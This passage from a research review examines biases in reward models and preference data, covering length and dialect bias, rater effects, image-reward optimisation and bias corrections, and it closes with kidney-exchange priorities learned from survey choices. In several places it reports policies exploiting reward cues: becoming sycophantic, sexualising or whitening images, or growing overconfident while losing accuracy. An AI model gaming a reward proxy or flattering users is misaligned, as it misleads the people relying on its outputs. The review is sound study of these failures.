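The training experiments used models of only 2 to 3 billion parameters and adjusted them by training a small set of added weights, which could make the base model's leanings harder to remove. The answers were mostly single words, although earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in longer ones. The 100,000 figure comes from one value contrast and one pair of base models, so it isn't a general threshold. The study doesn't compare the scores with what raters would choose, so it doesn't show whether the Llama model, the Gemma model or neither was closer to human preferences.

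Choices between responses to the same prompt also don't determine each prompt's average score. *Poolwise* (2026) split 356 prompts by length and found that all 17 public reward models it tested gave lower average scores to responses on the longer half, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. Human helpfulness ratings for the same responses showed no clear difference between the halves, and for 10 of the 17 models the gap was reliably larger than the human one. Part of the models' gap seems to come from the responses themselves, because differences remained when all the responses were scored under the same generic prompt. Like other differences between prompts, this gap mostly cancels out in ordinary reward training.

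### Dialect at each stage of training

In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) looked for the origin of gaps like those in *Rejected Dialects* by comparing texts with the same meaning in mainstream and African American English at successive stages of building a language model.

Differences appeared before any rater was involved. Tokenizers, which cut text into fragments for language models, used an average of 0.07 more fragments per word for the dialect than for mainstream English. Nine base models also predicted the dialect less well. Their average loss per fragment was 0.56 higher, so a typical fragment of the dialect got about 43% less probability. Elle then made models read text one character at a time. If the tokenizer caused the gap in accuracy on reasoning problems, this should have narrowed it, but the gap narrowed in four models and widened in five.

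She also measured how each text would change a base model's weights during training. On a scale where 1 means the changes are in exactly the same direction, the same problem written in two dialects scored 0.35, while two unrelated problems in mainstream English scored 0.57. Deleting 15% of the characters from a mainstream text had about the same effect as rewriting it in dialect. These models apparently learn something quite different from a problem when it is written in African American English.

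The results for reward models were less consistent. Elle had ten of them score the same correct answer to mainstream and dialect versions of a problem. The answer scored 0.43 higher on average with the mainstream version for algorithm problems, but 0.08 higher with the dialect version for logic and 0.14 higher for planning. There was no clear difference for mathematics. All the effects were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation. When the models scored single words, those found only in dialect texts scored higher than those found only in mainstream texts.

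Elle concludes that the disadvantage builds up at every stage. The evidence is good for tokenizers and base models, but at the reward stage it shows an unstable preference rather than an added penalty. The dialect was also in the prompt, and because the test had only one answer per problem, it can't show whether the dialect affected good and bad answers differently.

Elle trained no models and acknowledges that her experiments can't identify when the disparities arise. But her results make it hard to assume that raters caused the dialect penalty in *Rejected Dialects*, since base models already handle the dialect worse. Raters might have increased that penalty, reduced it or left it unchanged.

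### What the responses contribute

Raters can only choose among the responses they see, so an accidental feature of those responses can end up in the reward. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, tested this on PRISM and on an English subset of Community Alignment. They trained 25 reward models from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, in five groups of five, and left a different fifth of the raters out of each group's training data. They then compared how well the models predicted a choice when it was in their training data and when it wasn't. If models trained on a choice give it a probability of 90% and the others give it 40%, the 50-point difference measures how much the models memorised that choice.

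The responses in PRISM came from 21 chatbots. Apart from how strongly the rater had preferred one response, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which chatbots had written the pair. The reward models had learned the styles of chatbots that people tended to like. They scored responses in new pairs by those styles, and did much worse when a rater had picked the response from the less popular chatbot.

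The raters contributed to that bias, since the reward models broadly favoured the same chatbots as the raters did. But the choice of chatbots can also create a bias. Suppose the most accurate chatbot in the collection also opens every answer with a cheerful greeting. Raters who care only about accuracy would choose its answers, and a reward model could learn to reward the greeting. If the same raters had seen responses from other chatbots, they would have produced a different bias. Community Alignment avoids this problem by taking all the responses at each turn from the same model.

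Verhoeven and colleagues found that the reward models were much worse at predicting unseen choices by raters with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these raters had joined in a second recruitment wave, which Meta had added to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference from other raters in English proficiency or in the topics discussed, and they treat the pattern as an artefact of how the dataset was built. It could also be a real difference in taste that the reward models failed to learn from other people's choices. Education and recruitment wave overlap too closely to tell which explanation is right.

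The study also supports the suspicion that reward models exaggerate simple cues. The models relied on differences in length and complexity more for unseen pairs of responses than for pairs in their training data, where they had memorised the exceptions. They also predicted that people would choose responses that complied with a request, and had to memorise the cases where people preferred a refusal. The measures of sycophancy, however, explained little. The models predicted unseen choices less accurately when raters had chosen a response that accepted the user's framing without question over one that didn't.

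These are associations, since nobody changed the responses and retrained the models. Each held-out prediction is also based on only five reward models. But the exaggeration affects how much of the bias we should attribute to raters. If raters slightly favour longer answers and the reward model strongly favours them, the bias came from the raters, but training accounts for most of its size.

### Labels written by another model

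When an AI writes the labels, human raters are at most an indirect source of bias. The AI may have learned from human preferences, so it could still pass human biases on to the reward model, along with any of its own.

*Cheems* (2025), a project to build Chinese reward models, compared the preferences of human raters and GPT‑4o. GPT‑4o tended to choose whichever response came later, while people had no clear preference for either position. Both favoured the longer response when the difference in length was moderate, but people tended to choose the shorter one when the difference was very large. None of these preferences was strong. If the order of responses is random, GPT‑4o's position bias only adds noise. The shared preference for length would bias a reward model toward longer responses whether people or GPT‑4o wrote the labels, so a length bias in a finished reward model is weak evidence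 of who wrote them.

A reward model's bias towards flattery might be easier to trace to its source. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' test, AI judges favoured agreeable responses much more often than people did. A reward model trained on such judges' labels could therefore reward agreement even if no human rater had wanted it.

We can tell most clearly whether a biased reward model learned from people when researchers trained it themselves on known data. Human raters made the choices in WebGPT, HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment, while the Stack Exchange and Reddit data used readers' upvotes. RLCD's labels were automatic, so the length bias learned from them can't have come directly from human choices.

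It's much harder to tell how much bias comes from raters in the public reward models that most of the audits examined. Skywork's developers combined human and AI judgement, so the sensitivity to race and gender that Demir and colleagues found in a Skywork model can't be attributed to human raters. Christian and colleagues name their two training collections but don't report who labelled them. This doesn't weaken their main result, because both base models learned from the same labels. In Elle's earlier study, how closely reward models matched people's opinions varied more between models than between the groups she compared them with, but the models differed in too many ways to identify the cause.

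### Experiments that change the raters

The most direct test would be to have different groups of raters judge the same pairs of responses, fit a separate reward model to each group's choices, and compare the models' scores. No published experiment seems to do this. The closest ones train a chatbot directly on preferences, without a reward model.

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses about gender-related topics. The items they rated all came from the same pool of 1,761 prompts and responses. They then trained separate versions of seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups, and used GPT‑4o-mini to score the results.

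| Raters compared | Quality scored | Difference after training |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 |

All three differences were statistically significant, at roughly 3 to 5 percentage points. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between female and male raters. Training on the majority vote instead of individual ratings reduced it by only 0.158. How the ratings were combined therefore made more difference than the raters' gender, though majority voting also left fewer examples to train on.

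This is the best available evidence that changing the raters changes the trained model. But each person rated only five responses, and each response had about three raters, so the groups probably didn't judge exactly the same responses. Black and White raters may also have differed in other ways, such as country. The scores also depend on how GPT‑4o-mini judges emotional awareness. Black raters had found the original responses more emotionally aware than White raters did, so the groups may have meant different things by the term. A model trained on Black raters' feedback could score lower with GPT‑4o-mini and still suit Black users better.

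Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, used a lottery to pick 145 PRISM raters whose demographics matched those of American adults, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on only that panel's choices. GPT‑5.2 compared this model's answers with those of a model trained on all 1,394 raters' choices, judging them against principles written by about 1,000 Americans, and chose the panel-trained model's answers 61.8% of the time.

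That figure probably overstates the effect of the raters. PRISM participants chose their own topics, so a different panel also meant different prompts. The panel also supplied only a tenth as many pairs, so the model saw each one about ten times as often. Sana and colleagues shortened the training to check whether this mattered, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. But they trained on only one panel, and their confidence intervals don't account for the chance that another panel would have done worse.

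A second version of the experiment kept every pair and gave more weight to raters whom the lottery was more likely to pick. The resulting model won 52.0% of comparisons with the unweighted one (confidence interval 50.6% to 53.4%). This small effect is the cleaner estimate because the prompts and responses were the same. It still combines two changes, since the weighting also stopped people with many comparisons from counting more than people with few.

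Simulated raters are a poor substitute for human ones, though they would be cheaper. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) prompted AI judges to rate texts as members of particular groups. For politeness, only 5 of 11 group descriptions moved the judges' ratings in the direction in which that group really differed from the average, about what chance would give. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) instead builds training pairs from real survey answers, always marking a group's most common answer as the preferred one. This captures the direction of a group's opinion but treats a 55% majority as unanimous, so training on such pairs would exaggerate the differences between groups.

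The missing experiment could use existing methods. In DICES, every rater judged the same 350 conversations. If raters chose between pairs of responses instead of rating safety, researchers could train several reward models on each rater group's choices, using different random seeds, and repeat this with a second base model. They could then check whether changing the raters shifts the scores more than changing the seed or the base model does.

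## What training on a biased reward does, and what corrections achieve

A biased reward model does most of its harm when a developer optimises something against its scores. The harm is easy to see in image generators. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) audited six reward models that developers use to rate generated pictures. PickScore, ImageReward and HPS learned from people's choices or rankings. CLIP and VQAScore measure how well a picture matches its caption, and the sixth model predicts aesthetic appeal.

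### Pictures optimised against a reward

The generators in this study turn random noise into a picture in a single step. The researchers adjusted the noise with a procedure called ReNO. It scores the picture with a reward model, finds the small change to the noise that would raise the score fastest, makes that change, and repeats this 100 times. The generator itself doesn't change, so this isn't training, but it shows what kind of picture each reward model pushes towards.

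The researchers first used prompts that described a person doing something ordinary, such as riding a bike or eating a pizza, and named the person's gender and often their race. PickScore sexualised the pictures most, raising the share that an automatic classifier flagged as unsuitable for work by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The share of the visible person that was bare skin grew 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

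PickScore learned from anonymous users of a web app, who typed prompts and picked the picture they liked better. Their tastes are a plausible cause of the effect, but the study doesn't trace it to their choices. The size of the effect also varied between generators, so the reward model wasn't the only influence.

Another experiment tested whether optimisation changes the race or gender of the person pictured. Each prompt named one of 15 occupations but no race or gender. The researchers searched for starting noise that produced a particular kind of person, such as an Asian woman working as a doctor, then optimised for a higher reward. They classified the results by comparing each picture with portraits of people who had reported their own race and gender. Optimising for HPS turned 89% of the non-White people White, compared with 76% for ImageReward and 36% for CLIP, while White people nearly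 always stayed White. Optimising for ImageReward also turned more than 39% of the women into men.

Because these starting points were artificial, any disturbance might have made the generator return to the faces it draws by default. To test this, the researchers also ran the procedure in reverse, lowering the reward. The non-White people depicted then kept their race more often, which suggests that the reward caused much of the drift. However, CLIP also classified the images, and it may share errors with the reward models built on it.

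It is harder to say how large a bias in the scores produced these changes. Magid and colleagues scored matched sets of pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest on average, even when the caption called the person dishonest. But ranks don't show the size of a preference, and strong optimisation can make even a slightly preferred result almost certain. The output figures don't cleanly measure the score bias either. ReNO's default settings weighted the HPS score 500 times as heavily as the CLIP score, so the two scores may have affected the images to different degrees.

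A test of scores can also miss a bias altogether. PickScore showed a smaller racial preference than HPS in the ranking test, yet it sexualised women most. The test's matched pictures couldn't have revealed this because they were designed to differ only in who was shown.

The reward models also tended to follow occupational stereotypes, scoring men higher for jobs that mostly men hold in the United States and women higher for jobs that mostly women hold. But men still scored higher for many of the mostly female jobs, with no matching exception for women in the mostly male jobs.

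### Corrections to the labels

Developers can try to remove a bias from the labels, from the reward model or during policy training. Correcting the labels seems the most natural approach, since raters' biases enter there.

Asking raters the same question twice helps to identify those who answer at random, but it doesn't detect a bias they share. A rater who always picks the longer answer will repeat every choice, and so will be more consistent than one who weighs two close answers on their merits. A developer who dropped the less consistent rater would make the length bias worse.

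A broader pool of raters changes whose tastes the reward averages. The best-controlled estimate of its effect, from Sana and colleagues' reweighting of PRISM's raters, is small. Weighting raters to match the population also reduces precision. If a group makes up 5% of the raters but 20% of the population, each of its members counts 4 times and everyone else counts 0.84 times. By the standard formula for weighted samples, 1,000 raters then provide as much information as about 680 equally weighted ones.

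Balancing the data for length targets one cue directly, but it left Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT reward model with accuracy close to chance. According to Lamparth and colleagues, who surveyed 30 works on correcting rewards, Bu and colleagues (2025) balanced the same dataset and lost only 3.2 points of accuracy. But the chatbot they trained on the corrected reward won only 25% of comparisons with one trained on the uncorrected reward, and lost 45%. Its answers shrank to 125 tokens, shorter than the starting model's 198.

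Changing the mix of labels can also have odd side effects. In another experiment from that survey, researchers reweighted preference pairs to improve a reward model's results on a benchmark, but its accuracy on one set of easy pairs with harmless prompts fell by 44 points. They had given less weight to pairs in which a long, helpful response beat a short refusal, and the model apparently learned to score short refusals highly.

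### Separate scores for length and quality

Discarding data wastes whatever else the labels contain. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) keeps all the pairs and gives the reward model two outputs, one for quality, $r^Q$, and one for length, $r^L$. Training fits the sum of the two to raters' choices in the usual way. It also minimises

$$\left|\text{corr}(r^Q, L)\right| - \text{corr}(r^L, L)$$

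where $L$ is the response's length in tokens. This pushes the length score to follow length as closely as possible and the quality score to be unrelated to it. A further term keeps the two outputs from relying on the same internal features. The developer then throws the length score away and trains the policy on the quality score alone.

Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on human rankings from OpenAssistant. The correlation between score and length fell almost to zero, with little loss of accuracy.

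| Test pairs | Accuracy of ordinary reward model | Accuracy of ODIN's quality score |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Raters chose the longer response | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Raters chose the shorter response | 39.3% | 45.4% |

The bottom two rows suggest that the correction was far from complete. Raters chose the longer response in 66% of the pairs. The accuracies imply that the ordinary reward model chose it in about 78% and the corrected one in about 73%, still more often than the raters. This is possible even with a correlation of zero across all prompts.

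At equal length, GPT‑4 rated answers from policies trained on the quality score above those from ordinary reward training. It did so with both training algorithms, and eight students who compared a sample also preferred the quality-score answers. Later tests by others were less favourable. In Bu and colleagues' test, the ODIN policy won 28% of comparisons with an uncorrected policy and lost 31%, though its answers were a fifth shorter, so the comparison wasn't at equal length.

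Bu and colleagues also found that both balancing and two-score training more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted a longer answer. Their own method keeps the length score but weights it by prompt, so length can count differently for a request for a one-word answer than for a request for a detailed plan. The policy trained with this method won 37% of comparisons with the uncorrected one and lost 28%, and its answers were about an eighth shorter. These results come from a single training run, with a language model as judge.

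### Separate scores for groups of raters

Separate scores can also help when raters disagree. Li and colleagues brought different groups' scores closer together, with some loss of accuracy, but a developer can also keep them separate. The reward model takes the rater's group, or the individual rater, as an extra input and predicts that group's or person's choices. The rater's group or identity is then no longer hidden context, and the developer can decide afterwards how much each group should count.

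Training the policy to do as well as possible for whichever group is worst off protects minorities from being outvoted, but it requires information that preference pairs don't contain. Suppose one group prefers a warm reply to a blunt one by 1 in log-odds, and another prefers the blunt one by 3. The Bradley–Terry model gives the difference between the two replies' rewards for each group, but not where zero falls on each group's scale. If each group's less preferred reply scores 0, the first group's average reward is $p$ and the second's is $3(1-p)$, where $p$ is how often the policy writes the warm reply. The lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at a $p$ of 75%. If each group's preferred reply scores 0 instead, the rewards fit the labels equally well, but the averages are $-(1-p)$ and $-3p$, and the best $p$ is 25%.

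An average over groups avoids this problem because shifting a group's zero point changes the average for every response by the same amount. The developer still has to choose the weights and assume that a log-odds of 1 means the same strength of feeling in every group.

Smaller samples are another drawback. If a group supplies a tenth of the labels, an estimate from those labels alone has about three times the standard error of the pooled estimate. The problem is worse for individual raters. Even PRISM has few comparisons from each rater, and the public HH-RLHF data don't identify raters.

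### Penalties during training

A developer can leave the reward model alone and penalise the unwanted feature while training the policy. Park and colleagues added a length penalty to direct preference optimization. The method subtracts $\alpha$ points of reward for every token, which amounts to assuming that length explains part of each choice. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, one of their settings, a response 41 tokens longer than its rival is assumed to gain 0.41 in log-odds from length alone, which gives it a 60% chance of being chosen if the two are otherwise equal. The policy therefore learns less from a choice when raters pick the longer response and more when they pick the shorter one.

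The length penalty kept answers short with less loss of quality than a KL penalty did. Policies with a length penalty and a weak KL penalty wrote answers about as long as those of policies with only a strong KL penalty, but GPT‑4 preferred the length-penalized answers more often, by close to 20% on HH-RLHF and 15% on Reddit summaries. A strong KL penalty limits every kind of change, useful or not. Chen and colleagues also found that in ordinary reward training, a heavier KL penalty stopped answers from growing longer but made them worse.

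With the KL penalty at its weakest setting, the length penalty lowered the win rate on summaries from about 56% to 45%, by Lamparth and colleagues' reading of the results. Park and colleagues describe the decrease as slight and not statistically significant. But with 256 answers per setting, an 11-point fall is about 2.5 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. GPT‑4 tends to favour longer text, which may explain part of the fall.

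### When suppressing one cue changes another

A correction can reduce the bias it targets but shift some other unwanted feature, so the responses get no better overall. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution.

The mechanism is easiest to see if features of responses follow bell curves. Measure length and confident wording in standard deviations across the starting policy's responses, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between them. Suppose the reward gives $b$ points per standard deviation of length. With a KL weight of $\beta$, removing those points changes the averages of the optimal policy by

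$$\Delta_{\text{length}} = -\frac{b}{\beta} \qquad \Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho\, b}{\beta}$$

If hedged answers tend to be longer, $\rho$ is negative. With $\rho$ at −0.3, $b$ at 0.5 and $\beta$ at 1, average length falls by half a standard deviation and confidence rises by 0.15. Lamparth and colleagues describe this as optimisation pressure moving from one cue to another. In this simple case, though, the reward doesn't have to favour confidence, which rises because the policy writes more short answers and these contain fewer hedges. By the same formula, if longer answers tend to be more accurate, removing the reward for length makes the policy less accurate.

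The effect of correcting a reward model for length depends on how length correlates with quality in the policy's own responses, and that correlation may differ in a test set. For example, one chatbot's long answers might be repetitive, while another's might be long because they explain uncertainty. The same correction would cut repetition from the first chatbot's answers and explanations of uncertainty from the second's, but testing the reward model on a fixed set of responses would give only one result.

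Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four starting policies for which the same corrected reward gives identical results on the test set. After training, one policy simply improves. Another improves but also shifts an unwanted feature. The third is a case of substitution, and the fourth gets worse without any such shift. No test on fixed responses can tell the four apart, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. A tester who knows which features to measure can tell them apart by measuring the responses the policies write after training.

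They also looked for substitution in practice. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a Skywork reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They did four training runs per setting.

| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
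| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence in trivia answers | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The strongest penalty shortened responses by a sixth, but the model became more confident and much less accurate on trivia. Its confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. None of this happened without the penalty, so ordinary reward training wasn't the cause.

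The results for the strongest penalty are good evidence of a harmful side effect, but weaker evidence that the policy switched from length to confident wording to earn reward. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, and 15 of those 19 points came from the fall in accuracy. It isn't clear why accuracy fell. Multiple-choice results held up, so the model hadn't lost its knowledge in general. The penalty may have discouraged hedging too much, since eight tokens of hedging lowered the reward by 0.64 points. But the researchers didn't check whether the policy came to rely more on confident wording, or whether it refused more questions. The runs also varied a lot, with a 95% confidence interval for trivia accuracy from 29% to 52%.

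### How far substitution generalises

The experiment used one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts. The penalty also had no clear effect on sycophancy, which the researchers measured by how often the model abandoned its answer when a user objected. They point out that the model already gave in so often that the rate could not have risen much.

Length and sycophancy are related in other data. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 chatbot responses to Reddit users whom others had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict they described. Responses that endorsed the user's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, so a length penalty could favour them. But when the chatbots gave a separate verdict on who was at fault, siding with the user had no reliable link to length, so the correlation may depend on how sycophancy is measured.

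The researchers also re-tested two published length corrections by having reward models pick the best of 64 responses. The correction that subtracts a single length trend from all scores turned Skywork-Qwen-8B's slight preference for longer responses to the same prompt (a correlation of 0.07) into a stronger preference for shorter ones (−0.14). The corrected model's picks won only 48.2% of comparisons with its original picks. On mathematics problems, the same correction lowered AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%. Fein and colleagues' method of removing an internal direction did better. The corrected picks won 51.5% to 54.4% of comparisons for four reward models, but only 46.2% for AllenAI-Llama-8B. These are failures or partial failures on length itself, and they don't show that another cue took its place, because the researchers didn't measure other cues here.

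None of the 30 works in the survey reported enough to rule out substitution. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence comes from the re-tests. Twelve others reported better responses after training but didn't track other features that might have changed. The remaining thirteen didn't isolate the correction's effect on the quality of trained responses, so they are inconclusive. This doesn't mean that most corrections fail. Ruling out substitution is also a demanding standard, since a slight rise in confident wording may be acceptable if the answers are much better.

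Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing each correction by optimising at least two different starting models against the corrected reward, then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as quality. Developers could also test for bias against groups, for example by including prompts in African American Language. Passing these tests would show only that the measured features hadn't shifted.

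### Whose judgement is the standard

Someone also has to decide which features to correct for, because preference labels alone can't show whether a feature is relevant to quality. ODIN treats length as irrelevant, while Bu and colleagues treat it as relevant for some prompts.

If experts set the standard for correcting a reward model, someone still has to choose the experts. In DICES, the safety experts were stricter than the crowd, so a reward model corrected towards either group would look biased by the other's standard.

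The picture experiments involve a similar choice. Magid and colleagues expect optimisation to leave a person's race and gender alone unless the prompt mentions them. That makes sense for someone improving an existing picture, but it doesn't settle who should appear when a user asks for a new picture of a nurse. One developer might want the mix of people to match the actual workforce, and would then accept some of the link between scores and employment statistics. Another might want equal numbers of men and women, and would have to correct the same scores much further.

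A developer can at least report results for each group separately instead of giving only an average. This would reveal a trade-off like the one in Kirk and colleagues' experiment, where all-White panels raised average satisfaction but left non-White participants less satisfied. Someone would still have to decide whether to accept that trade-off.

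## Patient priorities learned from people's choices

The Bradley–Terry model can score both responses and people. If participants choose which of two patients should get a kidney, the model turns their choices into a priority score for each kind of patient. Unlike a chatbot's good answers, a kidney can go to only one patient, so scores that unfairly favor some patients make others less likely to get one.

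Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, learned patient priorities for kidney exchanges from people's choices. These programmes help patients who have a willing donor with an incompatible kidney. Two pairs can swap donors if each patient is compatible with the other's donor. In several countries, algorithms choose the swaps, often with weights that a committee set ad hoc. Freedman and colleagues used choices made by members of the public instead. They present this as a proof of concept and don't recommend using their priority scores in a real exchange.

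### Eight kinds of patient

The researchers first asked 100 online workers to name four attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Most didn't find race acceptable, so the researchers left it out of the next stage. The most popular attributes were age (80 for, 10 against), behaviour that affects health, such as diet or drug use (53 to 5), and general health (44 to 9). Age had an advantage because the instructions mentioned it as an example. Having dependents came fourth, at 18 to 5.

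The researchers then gave each of the top three attributes two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problems or skin cancer in remission. This makes eight profiles and 28 possible pairs. Another 289 workers judged all 28 pairs. The survey took them seven minutes on average, or at most about 15 seconds per choice.

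| Age | Drinking | Other health | How often chosen | Priority score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | Healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Past cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Frequent | Healthy | about 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | Healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Frequent | Past cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Past cancer | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70 | Frequent | Healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 |
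| 70 | Frequent | Past cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 |

These scores are the exponentials of the rewards in a reward model, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts a probability of 0.103/(0.103 + 0.070) ≈ 60% that a participant will choose a healthy 30-year-old who drinks frequently over a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks.

Taking logarithms shows how much each attribute lowered a patient's log-odds of being chosen. Being 70 instead of 30 lowered them by 2.2 to 2.7, depending on the other attributes. Frequent drinking lowered them by 1.8 to 2.3, and past cancer by 1.1 to 1.4.

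### Breaking ties in a simulated exchange

The scores never reduced the number of transplants. The algorithm first found the largest number of patients who could get a kidney, ignoring their profiles. It then looked for the set of transplants of that size with the highest total score. The survey gave no basis for accepting fewer transplants to favor high-scoring patients, because nobody had to choose between, say, two high-scoring patients and three low-scoring ones.

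Freedman and colleagues compared this algorithm with one that breaks ties arbitrarily, in 20 five-year simulations of each. Pairs entered and left the pool every day, and each match had a 50% chance of falling through. Both algorithms matched about 61.7% of pairs overall. Without priority scores, patients with every profile had roughly that chance of a match. With the scores, the algorithm matched the highest-scoring patients nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring ones. In later simulations with the same scores, reported in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020), the highest-scoring patients almost always got a match.

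Nearly all of the effect fell on patients who were already hard to match. A patient with blood type O can take a kidney only from a type O donor, and a type AB donor can give only to an AB patient. There are too few swaps for pairs like these, so the algorithm often has to leave some out, and it uses the priority scores to choose which. Other pairs are easier to match, and both algorithms matched them at similarly high rates. The survey didn't show participants any blood types, but their views about drinking mattered mostly for drinkers in hard-to-match pairs.

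The top score is more than four times the next one, but Freedman and colleagues point out that saving the top patient isn't necessarily four times as important. They therefore tried scores that kept the same order but fell in equal steps from 1 to 0.993, and the matches hardly changed. When two solutions differ by one patient, the algorithm picks the higher-scoring patient, however small the gap.

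The size of the gaps between scores can matter in more complicated ties, such as when the algorithm can save either the patients ranked first and last or those ranked second and third. The first and last have the higher combined score under the original scores (1.003 against 0.339), but the second and third do when the scores are evenly spaced (1.997 against 1.993). Such cases were apparently too rare to have much effect.

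A bias in people's choices therefore matters mainly when it changes the order of the profiles. The healthy 30-year-old who drinks frequently scores only 0.39 higher in log-odds than the healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks. An additional bias of 0.4 against drinkers would reverse their order, and the algorithm would then settle every simple tie between them in favour of the 70-year-old. A much larger bias in favour of the top profile would change almost nothing, because that profile already ranks first.

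### Values, blame and prejudice

The survey shows what people chose but not whether an exchange should act on those choices. A preference for younger patients could reflect the extra years they stand to gain. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 members of the public, most of whom would use age for reasons like this, though some worried about discrimination. But participants in the kidney survey were 37 on average, and some may have sympathised more with patients near their own age. Freedman and colleagues don't report whether older participants chose differently.

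The penalty for drinking is harder to judge. Some interviewees saw past drinking as a clue to how well a patient would look after a new kidney. Others thought patients should be held responsible for what they had done, and some objected to counting past behaviour at all. Survey participants who counted drinking for either reason would choose the other patient, and the priority score would be the same.

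The prediction that former heavy drinkers will take worse care of a new kidney is partly a factual claim, so transplant records could be used to test it. If former heavy drinkers keep their new kidneys as long as other patients do, that part of the penalty is a mistake. Whether blame is a good reason for a penalty is a moral question that the records can't answer.

The argument for considering blame is better known from liver transplants. *Responsibility and Priority in Liver Transplantation* (2009) discusses a 1991 paper by Alvin Moss and Mark Siegler, who argued that it may be fair to give lower priority to patients whose liver failure came from alcohol. Lower priority is less harsh for kidney patients, who can survive for some time on dialysis, while patients with liver failure die without a transplant. But the survey profiles give less reason for blame, because they mention five drinks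 a day before diagnosis without stating that drinking caused the kidney disease.

*Rationing, Responsibility and Blameworthiness* (2021) raises two objections to using responsibility in rationing. People can become less responsible for their past behaviour as they change, and someone can be responsible for an action without deserving blame for it. The first objection clearly applies here, because drinking after diagnosis disqualifies a patient from the waiting list, so the patients in the survey would have had to stop drinking.

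*Ethics of Making Patients Responsible* objects that such policies would make doctors blame their own patients, which conflicts with the ethical basis of their relationship. Leaving the ranking to an algorithm wouldn't fully solve this, because a doctor would still have to record how much the patient used to drink, and the patient would have a reason to lie.

People's choices against heavy drinkers could reflect blame for their conduct or prejudice against them as a group. A survey could test for prejudice by comparing drinking with a less stigmatised habit that carries the same risk to the kidneys. Freedman and colleagues mention soda as a habit that participants might have treated differently. If people penalised heavy drinkers more than those who drank a lot of soda, even when both had the same medical outlook, stigma would be a likely explanation.

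How much of the penalty against drinkers is attributed to stigma would affect the matches. If an exchange decided that stigma accounted for 0.9 of the roughly 2 points of log-odds and removed that part, three of the four kinds of frequent drinker would move up one place in the ranking. For example, a healthy young drinker would overtake a young patient with past cancer.

Leaving race out of the profiles kept participants from using it directly, and almost all interviewees said, unprompted, that race and gender were irrelevant. But Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that subtler bias could remain. If patients from one racial group were more likely to have a low-scoring attribute, they would get fewer of the contested kidneys.

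### One score for people who disagree

In every tie, the pooled scores rank the healthy young patient who rarely drinks above the one who drinks frequently, but some participants chose the other way. Freedman therefore used the same survey to estimate how much people differ. Her model gives each person their own weights for age, drinking and cancer, and assumes that these weights follow bell curves across the population. Whenever a new pair enters the exchange, the algorithm scores the possible recipients of that donor's kidney with a set of weights drawn at random from these curves, rather than with the donor's own weights.

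Freedman measured how each recipient ranked among the eight profiles, with 1 as the best rank, according to the weights drawn for that donation. The median rank was 3.24 with this method, 3.66 with the pooled scores and 4.06 without any priorities. All three methods matched about 62% of patients.

Some of the improvement is built in, because the algorithm tries to satisfy the same weights that determine the rank. The experiment doesn't show that participants would prefer the resulting matches. Drawing weights at random weakens the effect of the majority's preferences, since patients with unpopular profiles got kidneys more often than under the pooled scores. But it also gives every view some influence, including prejudiced ones that a majority would have outvoted. Two patients with identical profiles could also fare differently because of the draw.

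### People who change their answers

Some disagreement comes from people who answer the same question differently at different times. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to make the same kidney choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of two studies, 52 people answered at least half of the questions. Six comparisons appeared twice in each session, with the patients and their attributes in a new order each time.

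Participants gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time on three easy comparisons and 86–88% of the time on three controversial ones, which divided the group. Only five of the 52 participants never changed an answer. Across both studies, people gave their usual answer on controversial comparisons about 82–90% of the time.

These figures overstate people's consistency, because even someone answering at random has a "usual" answer that they give more than half the time. Judging by the average and spread for the divisive comparisons, two answers from the same person would conflict about 20% of the time, which is still less than the 32% for the raters who compared chatbot responses twice, three days apart.

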